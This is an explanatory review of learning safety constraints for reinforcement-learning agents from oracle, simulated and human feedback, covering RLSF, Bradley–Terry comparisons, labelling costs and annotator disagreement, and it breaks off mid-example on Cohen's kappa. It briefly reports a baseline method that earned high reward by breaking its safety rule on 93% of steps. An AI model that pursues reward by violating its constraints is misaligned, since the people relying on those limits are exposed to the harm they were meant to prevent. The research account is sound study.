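# Learning Safety Constraints from Simulated and Real Human Feedback

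## What is a learned safety constraint, and who supplies its labels?

A learned safety constraint is a limit on an AI system's behaviour that engineers estimate from examples of safe and unsafe conduct, because they cannot write the limit down as a rule. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Researchers mostly intend for people to label the examples, but in most of their experiments a short script does it.

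A driving agent's reward is easy to define, since a shorter trip is better, but it is much harder to specify what the agent must not do on the way. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes as examples, and notes that a complete specification would also have to cover every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, on matters where people's judgments differ. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) adds the case of a pothole. A slow car that leaves its lane to avoid one has done nothing wrong, while the same swerve at high speed on a clear road is unacceptable. A fixed limit on time spent outside the lane would treat the two alike. Simulators offer little help, because common driving benchmarks register a cost only when a collision occurs, not for a near miss, as *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh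 and Fleming, 2026) notes. A person who watches the two swerves can probably tell which one was reckless, and a learned constraint is meant to capture that judgment.

### The constrained problem

At each step the agent finds itself in a state $s$ (the positions and speeds of the cars, say) and takes an action $a$ (steer, brake). A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's way of choosing: it assigns a probability to each available action in each state. A trajectory $\tau$ is one run of the agent, here a whole trip, and a segment is a consecutive part of a trajectory, such as the ten seconds around an overtake. The reward function $r(s,a)$ measures progress on the task. The cost function $c(s,a)$ measures danger. In the simplest version it equals 1 when the state and action are unsafe and 0 otherwise, so that the total cost of a trip counts its unsafe moments. The threshold $d$ is the largest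 expected total cost that a policy may incur and still count as safe. The agent's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Researchers call this setup a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

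The constraint applies to the average cost, so with a threshold of 25, a policy that incurs no cost on half its trips and a cost of 50 on the other half counts as safe. Engineers who want something stricter can set the threshold to zero or, as Low and colleagues do, require that a given share of trajectories be acceptable (90% in their main experiments).

In ordinary safe reinforcement learning, engineers supply both the cost function $c$ and the threshold $d$. When the constraint is learned, $c$ is missing and $d$ may be missing too. Chirra and colleagues assume that the threshold is known, while Low and colleagues and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) take neither as given. The cost function and the threshold only make sense as a pair, because doubling both leaves the same policies satisfying the constraint. A "learned constraint" therefore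 means the estimated cost function together with its threshold.

Most of the algorithms that matter here enforce the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that works as a price on cost. They look for a solution to

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

and they do so by turns, as *SGPC* (2026) sets out, improving the policy at the current price and then adjusting the price. In its plainest form the adjustment is $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_c-d)\big)$, where $\hat J_c$ is the average cost of the latest batch of runs and $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose the threshold is 25, the latest trips averaged 40, and $\eta$ is 0.01. The price goes up by 0.15. It goes up again after the next batch if the average is still too high, and so on until a risky overtake loses the agent more than the saved seconds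 bring in. When the average falls below 25 the price drifts back down, though never below zero. PPO-Lagrangian, the version that recurs in this literature, combines this rule with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method for improving a policy in small steps.

The Lagrange multiplier responds only to costs the agent has already incurred, so the method promises safety eventually, not during training. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) warned that it often violates constraints during training, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) still treats oscillation during training as a problem to fix. The final policy can also violate the constraint. On the hardest of the three settings that Tetteh and Fleming used in the MetaDrive driving simulator, ordinary PPO-Lagrangian with a threshold of 25 produced policies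 whose cost exceeded 100 in 31.6% of test episodes, which alone puts the average above the threshold. Those policies were trained on the simulator's true cost function. A learned cost function adds its own errors, which the multiplier cannot correct because a hazard that the learned function assigns no cost has no effect on the multiplier.

### Forms of feedback

Chirra and colleagues call any source of feedback, human or not, an "evaluator." An evaluator can give feedback in several forms.

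| Form of feedback | What the evaluator judges | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| State label | One state and action | Unsafe: the car is a metre behind a cyclist and still accelerating |
| Segment label | A consecutive part of a trip | Unsafe: at some point in these ten seconds the car cut in too closely |
| Trajectory label | A whole trip | Safe: nothing on this trip went beyond acceptable limits |
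| Pairwise comparison | Two trips or two segments | The first trip was safer than the second |
| Stop signal | A run in progress | The safety driver takes the wheel |

State labels show exactly which states were unsafe, but even a short trajectory contains many states. Giving the whole trajectory one label takes far less work but doesn't show which state led to that label. Low and colleagues compromise by labelling a trajectory at checkpoints. If a run was still acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40.

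Labels on longer stretches can also mean different things. Chirra and colleagues count a segment as unsafe if it contains a single unsafe state, while Low and colleagues count a trajectory as unsafe only once its accumulated cost passes a tolerance. A trajectory with one brief lapse is unsafe under the first rule but may well be safe under the second. A script applies whichever rule its programmer wrote, but a person asked only "was that safe?" has to guess which rule to use.

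Comparisons ask less of the evaluator, who need not decide where acceptable driving ends. To turn comparisons into a cost function, researchers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $C(A)$ and $C(B)$ be the total costs that the learned function assigns to trips $A$ and $B$. The model gives the probability that the evaluator picks $A$ as the safer trip:

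$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{-C(A)}}{e^{-C(A)}+e^{-C(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(B)-C(A))}}.$$

The probability is 0.5 if the two costs are equal, about 0.73 if $B$'s cost is 1 higher than $A$'s, and about 0.95 if it is 3 higher. Training adjusts the cost function until the formula assigns high probability to the choices evaluators made.

The formula uses only the difference between the two trips' costs, so adding 100 to the cost of every trip changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore rank trips but cannot show whether the safer of two trips was safe enough, so the threshold has to come from further information or an assumption. The formula also assumes that evaluators often make mistakes when two trips are nearly equal and seldom when the gap is wide. That is a reasonable guess about people, but it does not fit an evaluator who overlooks a certain kind of hazard altogether.

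In self-driving cars, stop signals come from a safety driver, who takes control when the system is about to do something bad. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to agents that played Atari video games. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would have led to a catastrophe, such as shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. The program stored each state and action with a label for whether the person had blocked it, and a classifier trained on those labels then took over the blocking. Any action the person let through was labeled acceptable, so a catastrophic action missed through inattention was mislabeled rather than left unlabeled.

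How much a stop signal teaches depends on whether the steps where the overseer doesn't intervene also count as judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats emergency stops as only a supplement to other feedback, since they are infrequent and carry little information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a formal reason why they carry so little. An emergency stop compares part of a run with the whole of that run, while a comparison can pair any two runs, so comparisons leave less ambiguity about what the evaluator wants. Saunders and colleagues got more information from their overseer because they recorded a judgment at every step, including those where the person did nothing.

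Some methods need no evaluators and instead infer constraints from demonstrations by experts who respect those constraints. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) summarises this research. Good demonstrations are not always available, though, for instance when a robot arm moves quite differently from a human arm.

### Four kinds of evaluator

An oracle evaluator is a script that uses the environment's true cost function to assign labels without error. Chirra and colleagues used one throughout and wrote that experiments with real human subjects would be a valuable next step. Low and colleagues also used one in their main experiments.

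Researchers can add errors to an oracle to make it more realistic. In one set of tests, Low and colleagues flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the oracle's labels at random. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) went further in *B-Pref* and built a benchmark of simulated teachers with a range of "irrationalities", reasoning that nobody's preferences match the true reward perfectly.

A third source of labels is a language model, often one that can also process images. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) replaced manual cost labels with scores from a vision-language model, which judged a robot's behaviour against a written rubric. Such a model has no access to the true cost function and can make errors that nobody programmed. Tetteh and Fleming used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence, to score frames from a racing simulator against descriptions such as "the racecar is about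 to crash into the barrier". They found no evidence that the scores rose before collisions.

Labels can also come from people. In the paper by Saunders and colleagues, two of the authors served as overseers. Low and colleagues ran one small test in which a human annotator judged whether a simulated robot had fallen over.

The oracle is popular because a script can label trajectories as fast as the simulator runs, for almost no money. Low and colleagues tested twelve tasks, including one in which a simulated four-legged robot has to keep to a speed limit. For that task they used an average of 4,657 labelled trajectories per training run and repeated the training with eight random seeds, for a total of about 37,000 trajectories. If a person needed a minute for each, which is a guess and may be too low, labelling them would take about 620 hours. Saunders and colleagues estimated that their scheme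 would need years of human time on other Atari games, and Lee and colleagues call reliance on real human input "prohibitive" for anyone who wants to evaluate algorithms quickly.

Besides saving money and time, a scripted oracle gives the same label to the same trajectory every time, so another laboratory can rerun the experiment and compare two algorithms on equal terms. Most importantly, the correct labels are known. If an agent trained on them turns out to be unsafe, researchers can rule out labeling errors and look for the fault in the algorithm, whereas with human labels the fault may be in either the labels or the algorithm.

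Human labels also can't be checked against a known correct answer. In *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, reviewers watched videos of 240 episodes and marked each one safe or unsafe without seeing the automatic evaluators' verdicts. They agreed with about 96% of the automatic "unsafe" verdicts. The rest are not necessarily software mistakes, because a brief contact or a slightly too narrow clearance is hard to spot on video, so *SafeStage* does not treat the human labels as an error-free reference. A simulator's cost function can be declared correct by definition, but real roads have no such function, so safety labels there depend mostly on human judgment, despite its faults.

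If a driving agent learns its constraint from an oracle and stays under the true threshold, the method can recover a usable constraint from correct answers. That result doesn't show whether the method would also work with a person who missed one risky overtake in ten, or who considered half of them normal driving. The general question is what a result obtained with one evaluator shows about another. For the oracle and a person, the answer depends on how far people's labels differ from the oracle's and how much of that difference a learning method can tolerate.

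## How is a cost function learned from an oracle, and what does its success show?

Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which Chirra and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns a cost function from "safe" and "unsafe" labels while training a policy under that function. They prove that a policy that is safe under the learned cost is also safe under the true cost. In their experiments, an oracle provided all the labels.

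Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the agent runs its current policy and the evaluator labels some of the resulting trajectories. In the second, a neural network fits a cost function to the labels gathered so far, and PPO-Lagrangian improves the policy using this learned cost in place of the true one. The stages repeat until training settles. RLSF needs the cost threshold in advance. It also assumes that every step (a state and the agent's action in it) is either safe or unsafe, so the true cost is always 0 or 1.

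### From segment labels to a cost for each step

The evaluator first watches a whole trajectory, then labels each of its equal-length segments. A segment is unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. Chirra and colleagues considered two looser rules, one based on the number of unsafe states and the other on the evaluator's overall judgment, but rejected both because they expected people to apply them less consistently.

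Let $p(s,a)$ be the network's estimate of the probability that a step is safe. A segment from step $i$ to step $j$ is safe only if every step in it is safe, so its estimated probability of a "safe" label is a product:

$$p(\tau_{i:j})=\prod_{t=i}^{j}p(s_t,a_t).$$

The standard way to fit such a model is to adjust $p$ so that the evaluator's labels are as probable as possible. Each segment labeled safe adds $-\log \prod p$ to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and each segment labeled unsafe adds $-\log(1-\prod p)$.

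This works on short segments but fails on long ones. If the network is 99% confident about each step, a 10-step segment gets a probability of 0.90, a 500-step segment gets 0.007, and a 1,000-step segment gets 0.00004. Early in training, when the network's estimates are closer to 0.5, the product over 500 steps is below $10^{-150}$. An unsafe segment then adds almost nothing to the loss, whatever the network estimates for the individual steps, so the network can't learn from the label. When Chirra and colleagues tried this direct approach, the gradients (the numbers that determine how the network's parameters change) were very large at first and then either vanished or exploded.

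Their solution is to replace $1-\prod p$ with $\prod(1-p)$. With $y=1$ for a safe segment and $y=0$ for an unsafe one, the new "surrogate" loss is

$$L^{sur}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\sum_{t=i}^{j}\log p(s_t,a_t)+(1-y)\sum_{t=i}^{j}\log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The long product is now a sum, which doesn't collapse. In practice, each step gets the label of its segment, and the network learns to classify single steps. If a car cuts in too closely at one moment of a ten-second segment, every step in that segment is labeled unsafe.

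That is wrong about most of the ten seconds. The expression $\prod(1-p)$ is the probability that every step was unsafe, but the label only means that at least one was. The first probability can never exceed the second, so the surrogate loss is an upper bound on the original loss (Chirra and colleagues' first proposition), and reducing it lowers that bound.

The better reason to expect good results lies in how the wrong labels are distributed. An unsafe step makes every segment around it unsafe, so it only ever inherits the label "unsafe". A safe step inherits "safe" from some segments and "unsafe" from others. Let $d_g(s,a)$ be how often a step occurs in segments with a safe label, and $d_b(s,a)$ how often it occurs in segments with an unsafe one ($g$ for good and $b$ for bad; neither has to do with the threshold $d$). The step's contribution to the loss is $-d_g\log p-d_b\log(1-p)$, which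 is smallest when $d_g/p=d_b/(1-p)$, or

$$p_*(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)}.$$

This is just the share of the step's appearances that fell in safe segments. RLSF then cuts at one half. A step gets a learned cost of 1 if $p_*$ is below 0.5, meaning that it turned up more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and a cost of 0 otherwise. Some invented counts from driving show how this can go right and wrong:

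| Step | In safe segments | In unsafe segments | $p_*$ | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady driving in lane | 900 | 100 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Approaching a slower car, still at a safe distance | 30 | 70 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Cutting in a metre ahead of another car | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Approaching a slower car is harmless, but in these runs it usually came just before a reckless overtake, so it gets a cost. In the slides for their conference talk, Chirra and colleagues assume that each safe state is labelled "safe" at least once. That isn't sufficient with a cutoff of one half, because the approach to the slower car was labelled "safe" 30 times and was still classified as unsafe.

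### The learned cost errs towards caution

All the mistakes in this scheme go in one direction. An unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so its $p_*$ is 0 and its learned cost is always correct. Only safe steps can get the wrong cost. Writing $c_*$ for the learned cost, the third proposition states that for any fixed policy

$$J_{c_*}(\pi)-J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{I}\big[c(s_t,a_t)=0\ \text{and}\ d_b(s_t,a_t)>d_g(s_t,a_t)\big]\Big],$$

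where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. The right-hand side adds up the policy's visits to safe steps that carry a false cost. It can't be negative, so the learned cost is never lower than the true cost. It follows that any policy which stays within the threshold on the learned cost also stays within it on the true cost. If the threshold is 25 and a policy has a learned cost of 24, of which 6 comes from harmless approaches to slower cars, its true cost is 18.

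This corollary is a strong result for such coarse labels, but it depends on idealised conditions. The evaluator must have labelled every state at least once, and the learned function must be the exact optimum, not a network's approximation of it. The labels must also be correct, because the proof relies on no unsafe step appearing in a segment labelled safe.

In exchange for the guarantee, the agent may avoid things that were safe. Shorter segments reduce the false costs, but only a segment length of one, where the evaluator labels every step, is certain to remove them. Chirra and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If the learned cost is too low somewhere, the policy goes there, the evaluator labels the new trajectories, and the error gets corrected. If it is too high, the policy stays away, so the evaluator never provides the labels that would correct it. They use this to partly explain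 a side experiment in which the policy became too cautious when training kept only about the last two rounds of labels.

They also tried raising the threshold by a constant to offset the excess caution. This improved performance on the Car Circle task, and larger constants improved it more. But the guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the overestimate, which can't feasibly be calculated in advance. An experimenter with an oracle can check the true cost afterwards to see whether the constant was too large, but that check isn't available with human evaluators.

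### Which trajectories the evaluator labels

An agent can produce tens of thousands of trajectories during training, too many for anyone to label. RLSF therefore shows the evaluator only trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar states, on the grounds that the network is most likely to be wrong about states it has no labels for.

Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so the program needs a way to decide that two of them are near enough. It multiplies each state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the result, a technique called SimHash. Similar states usually produce the same string of pluses and minuses. The program counts how often each string has occurred in the trajectories that the evaluator has already seen, and a state is novel if its count is zero. A trajectory goes to the evaluator if it has at least $e$ novel states, where $e$ is a number that the experimenter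 chooses. (The paper's printed pseudocode has the test the wrong way round, but the text is clear.)

As training goes on, the agent meets fewer new states, so the method requests fewer labels without a preset schedule. In one comparison with three random seeds, it used about 1,950 queries and did better than four alternatives with a budget of 2,000. The alternatives combined a constant or decreasing number of queries per round with trajectories chosen either at random or because the network's predictions for them were least certain. In a separate check, the network's predictions were less accurate on novel trajectories than on familiar ones.

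The rule does not send familiar trajectories back for a second label. With an oracle, this reduces labeling without losing information, because the second label would always match the first.

### What the experiments found

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios, with six random seeds each. In the Circle tasks, a simple robot has to move around a circle without crossing two boundary lines. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d are simulated running robots with a speed limit. In Goal, the robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and in Push it also has to move a block to the target. They compared RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true cost function. They reported only the best run for PPO-Lagrangian but the average over seeds for RLSF, so the comparison if anything put RLSF at a disadvantage.

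| Task | The evaluator labels | Reward with true cost (best run) | Reward with learned cost (mean) | True safety under learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | Whole trajectory | 45.3 | 36.4 | 1.9% of steps unsafe |
| Car Circle | Whole trajectory | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.5% of steps unsafe |
| HalfCheetah | Whole trajectory | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.06% of steps unsafe |
| Walker2d | Whole trajectory | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.05% of steps unsafe |
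| Point Goal | Every state | 26.2 | 24.7 | Cost 35.1, limit 40 |
| Car Goal | Every state | 27.4 | 24.3 | Cost 41.3, limit 40 |
| Point Push | Every state | 6.0 | 2.7 | Cost 30.5, limit 35 |

By the researchers' count, RLSF earned at least about 80% of the reference reward on 7 of the 11 tasks. It did worst on the two Push tasks, where it earned about half the reference reward or less. The first four tasks in the table have a threshold of zero, which neither RLSF nor the reference runs met exactly. On Point Circle, for instance, the reference run spent 0.4% of its steps outside the boundaries.

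Two rival methods that learn by imitating good trajectories did much worse even with a perfect label for every trajectory the agent produced, so the tests are not easy to pass. On Blocked Swimmer, where a swimming robot must not go past a certain point, one of these methods earned an excellent reward by breaking the rule on 93% of its steps.

As the second column of the table shows, a single label for a whole run was enough where the constraint was a boundary or a speed limit. In Goal and Push, the agent touches small obstacles only briefly, and a label on a long run gives too little information about where the contact happened, so Chirra and colleagues used a label for every state. They did the same in the driving scenarios, because an untrained driver was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe. With no safe segments, $d_g$ is zero everywhere and every step gets a cost.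 RLSF's main claimed advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to label single states, but this was still necessary in the tasks most like the motivating example.

A further experiment trained Doggo, a four-legged robot, using a frozen cost function learned on Point, a simple robot that is much easier to control. The cost function depended only on sensor readings of the surroundings, not on the robot's own speed and acceleration. On Circle, Doggo earned a reward of 2.00 and broke the constraint on 0.18% of steps with the transferred cost, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% with the true cost. On Goal, the transferred cost gave a reward of 1.20 and an average cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9. These are averages over three seeds, so the differences may not mean much, but they match the lower reward and fewer violations that an overly cautious cost function should produce. The transfer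 also shows that the network had learned something about the hazards themselves and not just about how the Point robot moves.

Low and colleagues later ran RLSF on eight tasks as a comparison for their own method, with a threshold of 25. The average true cost was below the threshold on seven tasks, and below 6 on five of those. On Ant, another running robot, RLSF earned about a third less reward than PPO-Lagrangian did with the true cost. On the eighth task, CarCircle1, the average cost was 33.8 and varied very widely between seeds. The corollary ought to rule this out, so either one of its conditions failed or the policy didn't meet the threshold even on the learned cost. One possible cause is the labels. Low and colleagues describe a single labelling scheme for both methods, based on accumulated cost. If they applied it to RLSF as written, a segment containing unsafe states could still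 be labelled safe.

### How many hours of human labelling this would take

In these tests by Low and colleagues, an RLSF training run used on average between 3,244 labelled trajectories (PointCircle1) and 15,227 (Walker2d). The script gave a label every 20 steps, or 25 labels per trajectory in the Circle tasks and 50 in the running tasks. Assuming again that a person could label a whole trajectory in one minute is generous, because it leaves 2.4 seconds per label in the Circle tasks and 1.2 seconds in the running tasks.

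| Task | Labelled trajectories per run | Hours at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 3,244 | 54 |
| PointCircle2 | 3,422 | 57 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,349 | 72 |
| Hopper | 6,690 | 112 |
| CarCircle1 | 7,479 | 125 |
| CarCircle2 | 7,601 | 127 |
| Ant | 9,036 | 151 |
| Walker2d | 15,227 | 254 |

These figures are for one run. With eight seeds per task, the whole comparison would have taken about 7,600 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person.

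The counts in the original paper are mostly lower. Chirra and colleagues needed 647 trajectories for Blocked Swimmer, with one label each, which a person could finish in about eleven hours. For Walker2d they needed 4,170, far fewer than Low and colleagues, who used a different threshold, labelling schedule and way of sampling trajectories. The number of labels evidently depends a lot on the set-up. Tasks with state-level labels needed far more. Point Goal used 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps, or 7.9 million labels, which would take almost 2,200 hours for a single run at one second per label. The lane-change scenario used about 3,500 trajectories of 100 steps, which would take nearly 100 hours at the same speed.

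So it would be practical to run the simplest RLSF experiments with human feedback, but not the hardest ones without some way to apply each answer to many steps. A person could mark the start and end of a collision on a video instead of judging every frame, but that would be a different form of feedback, with its own errors around the marked times.

### What recovering a known function shows

In these experiments, the experimenter writes the true cost function into the simulator, and the script uses it to label trajectories. The network reconstructs the function from the labels, and the agent trains on the reconstruction. The experimenter then scores the agent's policy with the same true cost function that produced the labels.

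The experiment therefore measures how well RLSF can reconstruct a hidden function from a limited number of coarse labels. Recovering it is a real achievement, since the rival methods failed to do so. But the labels and the score both come from that function, so the experiment can't show whether the function itself is sensible. If the boundary lines in the Circle task stood at 0.5 instead of 0.7, the script would label accordingly, the agent would learn the narrower corridor, and the score could be just as good.

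This leaves two gaps in the evidence about people. One is whether they could supply the labels. In HalfCheetah, the speed limit is half the top speed that an unconstrained agent reached in training. Under the one-unsafe-state rule, a run of 1,000 steps is unsafe if the robot exceeds that limit at even one step. The script reads the speed from the simulator, but a person watching a video would have to notice that the robot ran at 51% of top speed rather than 49% for a single frame, which nobody can do by eye. The experiment shows that such labels are informative enough for RLSF, but it gives no reason to think that a person could produce them.

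The results also don't show whether people would accept the finished policy. In the driving scenarios, a car counts as too close to another if it enters an ellipse around the other car. The ellipse is about 2.2 times as long as it is wide, and its formula includes distances but not the speed at which the gap is closing. A passenger probably cares a good deal about closing speed and might well reject a policy even if the car never enters the ellipse, but the score would not reflect that objection.

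Chirra and colleagues want to learn the cost function because a complete definition of unsafe driving is so hard to write. But to test the method in the driving scenarios, they had to write one, and it took a few lines covering the edge of the road, the direction of travel, the speed limit and the ellipse. Every oracle experiment needs a cost function written in advance, so these experiments can only cover constraints that somebody was able to write down. Such constraints may be easier to learn than the ones nobody could.

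For the same reason, the experiments don't test some of RLSF's design choices. Chirra and colleagues chose binary labels over numerical scores, and the one-unsafe-state rule over looser ones, because they expected people to be more consistent that way. A script is perfectly consistent under any rule, so the experiments can't show whether these choices were right.

It makes sense to test RLSF with an oracle first, because this separates the algorithm's performance from the effects of labelling errors. If RLSF had failed with perfect labels, there would be little point in paying people to provide imperfect ones. Chirra and colleagues also have in mind automatic evaluators that need too much computation to run on every trajectory, such as a cost calculation in a very detailed simulator, and the oracle results apply more or less directly to that use. They acknowledge the limits of their evidence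 and call for experiments with people.

The defence holds for the claim that RLSF learns well from correct labels, but not for the claim that RLSF would make a system safe by the standards of the people who label its behaviour. The paper's experiments are consistent with the second claim, but they would have come out the same way if it were false.

### Simulated evaluators in newer theory

Two theoretical papers from 2026 continue the practice, with evaluators that make mistakes. Both have "human feedback" in the title and study systems, such as chatbots, that should be as helpful as possible while remaining harmless enough. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that two Lagrange-multiplier algorithms converge to the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable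 Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, want every policy run during training to satisfy the constraint, including the slightly altered policies that their algorithm tests to choose the direction of its next update.

In both papers, several evaluators answer each question, and their answers are random draws. Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. Judgments of a single trajectory follow the same curve, with the required minimum in place of the second trajectory. If $U(\tau)$ is the true harmlessness of a trajectory and $b$ the required minimum, each evaluator calls the trajectory harmless with probability

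$$P(\text{harmless})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(\tau)-b)}}.$$

The algorithm estimates a trajectory's margin over the minimum by inverting the formula, using the share of evaluators who said "harmless". Suppose the true margin is 1. Each evaluator then approves the trajectory with probability 0.73, so about 187 of 256 evaluators will approve it. The natural logarithm of the ratio of approvals to rejections, 187/69, is 1.00, which recovers the margin. With 8 evaluators the estimate is much rougher. Six approvals give a margin of 1.1, but five give 0.5 and seven give 1.9.

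Liu and colleagues used 16, 64 or 256 independent simulated evaluators per question, on an artificial problem with 10 states and 4 actions. With their first algorithm, increasing the number of evaluators from 16 to 64 produced most of the improvement in reward, and the number of evaluators had almost no effect on constraint violations. Chen and colleagues used 8 or 64 evaluators on a problem with 6 states, and 256 in a test with a small language model. On the 6-state problem, about two thirds of the policies that Liu and colleagues' second algorithm produced during training violated a constraint. None of the policies from Chen and colleagues' algorithm did, but they earned less reward.

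These evaluators are less idealised than an oracle because each can be wrong, but as a group they are just as convenient. Their errors are independent, so they average out, and the algorithm has the exact formula that generated them. Liu and colleagues state that they assume a known preference model. The method also depends on the errors. If all 256 evaluators were flawless, they would all give the same answer, and the algorithm would learn only which side of the limit the trajectory fell on, not how far from the limit it was. The same would happen if 256 people shared a misconception, except that their answer might be wrong.

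Training also requires far more answers than people could realistically supply. In the smaller of Chen and colleagues' two settings for the 6-state problem, evaluators check 512 trajectories against three constraints and compare 256 pairs on four criteria in each round. With 8 evaluators per question, that makes 20,480 answers per round and about 41 million over a full run of 2,000 rounds, which would take more than 11,000 hours at one second per answer. The theory gives little reason to expect a quick reduction, because the leading term in their bound on human queries grows with the eighth power of the desired precision, so halving the permitted error multiplies that term by 256.

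Chen and colleagues' language-model test comes closest to real human judgment. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores they treated as true came from Beaver-7B, a pair of models that other researchers had fitted to human annotations. They used these scores both to simulate the evaluators' answers and to evaluate the trained policies. The new algorithm kept a positive safety margin throughout, and helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. Both results are measured on Beaver's scale, so they apply to people only as far as Beaver's scores match how people would judge the same answers.

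## How often do people err and disagree when they judge safety?

The simulated evaluators in those theoretical papers err independently, so their mistakes cancel out in a large enough group. Real people's labels vary for at least four reasons, and a larger group helps with only some of them. No single error rate covers them all, because agreement depends heavily on the question. People rarely disagree about whether a picture contains a stop sign, but they often disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

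### Four reasons why labels vary

Some variation comes from slips of attention. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, had three people with a background in automotive engineering watch top-down replays of real traffic at moments when a simulated emergency brake would have fired. In 38 of the replays, the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped, a possible fault in the data that the three had been told to flag. Each caught between 50% and 97% of the overlaps, and all three missed the same one. In three other replays, at least one person flagged an overlap when the road users had only passed close to each other. Whether two outlines overlap has a correct answer, so a second look would usually settle it.

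A person can also judge the same thing differently on different occasions. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, showed 32 people a few automated trips in a driving simulator and then repeated them. Before the repeats, the researchers falsely told everyone that the car might now hit a pedestrian. One participant then found the livelier driving style more aggressive than before and was surprised to learn that the run was identical. At most one of those impressions can match the participant's settled opinion of the ride, if the participant had one.

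Ambiguity in the item or the instructions is a third reason. Betschinske and Peters found three meanings in the literature for the claim that a car was "required" to brake: the driver would have wanted it to, the situation was objectively dangerous, or a collision would otherwise have been inevitable. If a car brakes hard for a cyclist whom it would have passed with 20 centimetres to spare, the braking was probably required under the first meaning but not the third. Unless the intended meaning is specified, two careful people can give opposite labels even when they agree about what happened.

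Finally, people can understand a question the same way but apply different standards. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests to a chatbot that they look for "the lynching tree" and gets a cheerful reply. Of 104 people in the United States who judged the conversation, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 23 Black evaluators, 70% said "unsafe", compared with 36% of the 25 White evaluators. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence explain the difference. If so, people won't reach a correct answer by rereading the conversation, and somebody has to decide whose standard the chatbot should meet. But some of those who said "safe" may not have recognised the reference, which would be closer to a slip, and nobody can tell from the label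 alone whether they did.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that different causes of disagreement need different treatment. Slips and misunderstandings call for training and quality control, ambiguity calls for clearer instructions, and differences in values call for deliberation about whose view to follow. They concede that ambiguity is hard to separate from differences in values. For example, a rule that a chatbot should encourage "a sense of brotherhood" is vague, but nobody can make it precise without taking a side on what brotherhood requires.

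### Three ways to measure consistency

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two evaluators give the same label. It is easy to understand but misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who nearly always say "safe" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both evaluators labeled at random, each using labels at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

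Suppose two evaluators, A and B, each label 1,000 driving segments, and each calls 30 of them unsafe:

| | B says unsafe | B says safe |
|---|---|---|
| A says unsafe | 10 | 20 |
| A says safe | 20 | 950 |

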